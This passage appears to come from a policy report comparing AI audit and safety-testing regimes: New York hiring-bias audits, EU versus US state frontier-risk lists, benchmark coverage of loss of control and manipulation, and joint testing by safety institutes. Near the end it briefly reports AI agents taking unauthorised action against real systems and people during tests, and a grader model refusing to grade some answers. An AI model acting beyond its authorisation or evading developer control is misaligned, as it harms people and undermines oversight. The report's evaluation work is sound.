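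The city's rules also give auditors a lot of freedom in what evidence they use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that auditors may exclude some historical data, such as particular periods, if they disclose it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows "that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male.

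Sixteen per cent of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. In at least one, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores favour a group only by chance, however the tool treats real people. This audit comes closest to producing a document instead of a test, although the auditor ran some calculations.

The choice of groups shows most clearly that rules shape tests. Nearly every audit covered only the sexes and races that the law lists, leaving out other usual categories such as age and disability. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that tailors their audit firm's broader bias audit to the law's requirements. The firm could already test more, so technical limits did not confine it to the law's list.

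Employers also publish unfavourable results. In 53% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues analysed, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is consistent with Wright and colleagues' much lower figure, because an audit with 20 ratios counts towards the 53% if just one is below 0.8, and the later sample is larger.

A narrow test can also miss differences that a wider one finds. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined the whole process at Barcelona's public employment agency. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, which is not a significant difference. But women were shortlisted at 0.79 times the rate of men for jobs with mid-range salaries and 0.76 times the rate for full-time jobs, and pay gaps persisted within 15 of 20 sectors.

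The study concludes that a New York-style audit would have cleared the agency. That may be slightly unfair, since New York's definition of selection includes stages before hiring, so an auditor could have examined shortlisting. But the auditor would not have had to separate the jobs by salary or hours, which is where these differences appeared.

### Risk lists for frontier models

Developers of the most advanced AI models have to reconcile different lists of risks. In the EU, they can sign a code of practice and use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act's duties on models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories must always assess four specified risks and also look for others, such as risks to public health or fundamental rights. The laws of California, New York and Illinois address catastrophic risks, a narrower category.

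| Risk in the EU code | Closest match in the state laws |
|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents | Expert-level help in making or releasing such a weapon |
| Help with large, sophisticated cyberattacks | A cyberattack by a model without meaningful human supervision |
| People losing the ability to direct, change or shut down a model | A model evading the control of its developer or user |
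| Harmful manipulation of large groups or powerful decision-makers | None |

The state laws also count a risk only above their thresholds for casualties or property damage. The lists overlap less than they may appear to in the table. A model that helps a criminal gang attack a power grid falls under the EU's list, but arguably doesn't count as a cyberattack under the state laws, because the gang is supervising it. A developer that tested only for the states' risks could skip manipulation.

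Companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), almost two years before the EU code was final. By December 2025, 20 companies had promised to publish one and 12 had done so. Lawmakers may have copied the companies' lists of risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control, as much as the companies followed these laws.

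Manipulation is a better test of the code's influence, since only the EU list includes it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares developers' frameworks with the code and gives each framework's date. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, three months before the final code, and left persuasion out of the categories it tracks. Google DeepMind's dates from September 2025, two months after the code, and added harmful manipulation to the capabilities that can trigger extra safeguards.

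That timing fits the idea that the code changed what a developer tests for. But Google DeepMind was already studying persuasion by AI models before the code existed, so it might have added the category anyway. Comparing it with Meta, which declined to sign the code, would help only a little, because Meta has the same duties under the AI Act.

By mid-2026, the evidence was still mostly about when developers published their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. A developer can therefore list a risk without defining what counts as passing, and two supervisors could both approve the list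 but later disagree about whether the results pass.

Model scores give another, weaker indication. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 18 models from nine developers on the code's four risks, scored from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. Seven of the nine developers got their lowest score on harmful manipulation. Anthropic, for instance, scored 86 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and 60 on manipulation.

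Developers may have worked less on the risk that appears in only one set of rules. The tests for manipulation may also be harder, since nothing makes the four scales comparable. The researchers rewrote the test questions, and a human reviewer found that the manipulation questions lost their original meaning more often than the others. The scores are therefore a reason to look at what developers test internally, but they don't prove that the rules explain the pattern.

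### One model, several sets of documents

A developer could run every test once and show the results to every supervisor. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a fictional developer, draws mainly on the EU code and secondarily on California's law and companies' existing policies. One document of this kind could cover both lists if it followed the longer one.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports two opposing predictions, one of which is that developers will sell the same model everywhere and vary the paperwork. European customers would get full risk assessments, and customers elsewhere would get minimal disclosures. Data protection law was different because companies had to rebuild their systems for Europe and then had no reason to keep a weaker version for other markets.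 With AI, the main expense is training the model, so a second set of documents adds little to the cost.

The opposing argument is that the EU code becomes the minimum worldwide, at least for companies that signed it, because its safety measures apply to the model itself. A developer that trains a model to refuse certain requests would have to pay to keep a less restricted version for other countries.

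These predictions are partly compatible because they concern different duties. Safeguards trained into a model apply in every market where it is released, but a developer can share a risk report with EU authorities alone. Tests fall between the two, because a developer that has tested for manipulation has the result for every market but can choose where to publish it. The EU's reading could determine which tests developers run, even if authorities and customers elsewhere never see the results.

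This depends on the EU enforcing the duty, because few others could. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of 20 jurisdictions without a leading AI developer, a sample that includes the EU but not the United States or China. Just 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and only the EU required model developers to carry out evaluations. In terms of the invented example, most supervisors in the sample have an inspection probability of zero, however demanding their guidance is.

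### What public benchmarks cover

Two supervisors who agree on the risks still need tests for them. The cheapest kind is a public benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how well six well-known benchmarks cover the EU code. They had a language model label 194,955 questions with the capabilities and tendencies listed in the code, such as autonomy or a tendency to hallucinate. On a sample of 597 questions, the model's labels agreed well with those of human experts (kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, where 1 is perfect agreement).

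They then decided which capabilities and tendencies contribute to each of the four risks.

| Risk | Relevant questions | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88% |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% |

None of the questions tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research. Nearly all of the 844 questions on loss of control were about misalignment with human intent. Most of those tested knowledge of ethical theories, using philosophy exam questions that a model could answer perfectly and still resist being switched off.

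The 88% for manipulation is just as misleading in the other direction. About 94% of that count comes from questions on hallucination and discriminatory bias. Many of the hallucination questions come from a general knowledge exam, and Prandi and colleagues counted wrong answers about history or chemistry as hallucinations. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, tested whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. A developer could therefore cite many results on "harmful manipulation" without having tested whether its model can persuade anyone.

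The code doesn't state which capabilities contribute to which risk, so the researchers had to decide this themselves. A different team could reasonably have decided that hallucination and bias don't contribute to manipulation, which would have cut the coverage of manipulation from 88% to about 6%. Supervisors using the same code and benchmarks could disagree in the same way.

However, the study is weak evidence of what developers test. It covers public benchmarks that were popular up to 2025, mostly tests of knowledge and reasoning, but not the specialised tests that developers run internally. Better public tests also exist. For their 2026 dashboard, Emmerson and colleagues selected 1,188 questions from 19 benchmarks and found material for all four risks. They accept that coverage remains uneven and that experts may disagree about which benchmark gives the best evidence of a risk.

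Question lists also have limits that choosing better questions can't remove, particularly for loss of control. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two developers described AI agents that took unauthorised action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute counted 19 such events in ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. These were actions, not answers to questions, and a developer that keeps only the final score would have no record of them.

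### When several teams run the same test

Government AI safety institutes have run tests together, which can show how much a result depends on the tester. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its academic knowledge, its ability to stick to a supplied text without inventing facts, and its performance in several languages. They reported that small differences in method could affect the results.

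Small differences in method can matter even when every team has the same model and questions. Each team chooses the exact wording of the prompt, how many attempts the model gets, who marks the answers and how to combine the marks. Emmerson and colleagues kept the models fixed and varied the method, so their dashboard gives a closer look at some of these choices.

Researchers asked each question in four reworded forms and once more inside a simulated workplace with documents and some pressure to finish a task. A model that scores 90 on four versions and 20 on the fifth has an average of 76 and a worst case of 20. The 18 models' overall scores were 14 to 37 points lower when the researchers counted only the worst version of each question. If one authority applies the duty to typical behaviour and another applies it to the worst foreseeable behaviour, they could draw opposite conclusions from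 the same file.

The graders were a smaller source of variation. Two language models graded the open-ended answers, and they agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other, with a kappa of about 0.8. However, one of the models refused to grade 12 of the sampled answers. Rewording was a bigger concern, since the human reviewer thought only 83% of the sampled rewordings still tested the original harm. Some of the difference between versions may therefore come from changed questions rather than an unreliable model.

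Supervisors could also disagree about whether a capable model needs a higher safety score. The dashboard lets users combine a safety score *s* with a capability score *c*, both out of 100, by choosing a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

score = s¹⁻ʷ × (100 − c)ʷ

For example, a strong model might score 80 for safety and 60 for capability, and a weak one 60 and 20. If capability is ignored (*w* = 0), the strong model scores higher overall, 80 to 60. With equal weights (*w* = 0.5), the weak model scores higher, 69 to 57. Capability lowers the overall score because a capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. Neither weight is wrong, and rerunning the test would not help the supervisors choose between them.

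Joint testing is therefore most useful for disagreements about evidence. If two teams get different results, they can exchange settings one at a time until they find the one responsible, then agree on how to set it. Shared code, such as the French library for testing whether models reveal personal data, makes this easier. But the institutes can't turn such an agreement into a rule. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the evaluation bodies in their sample had the power to act on their findings. A developer would therefore follow the agreed settings only if it wanted to or if an authority with enforcement powers adopted them.
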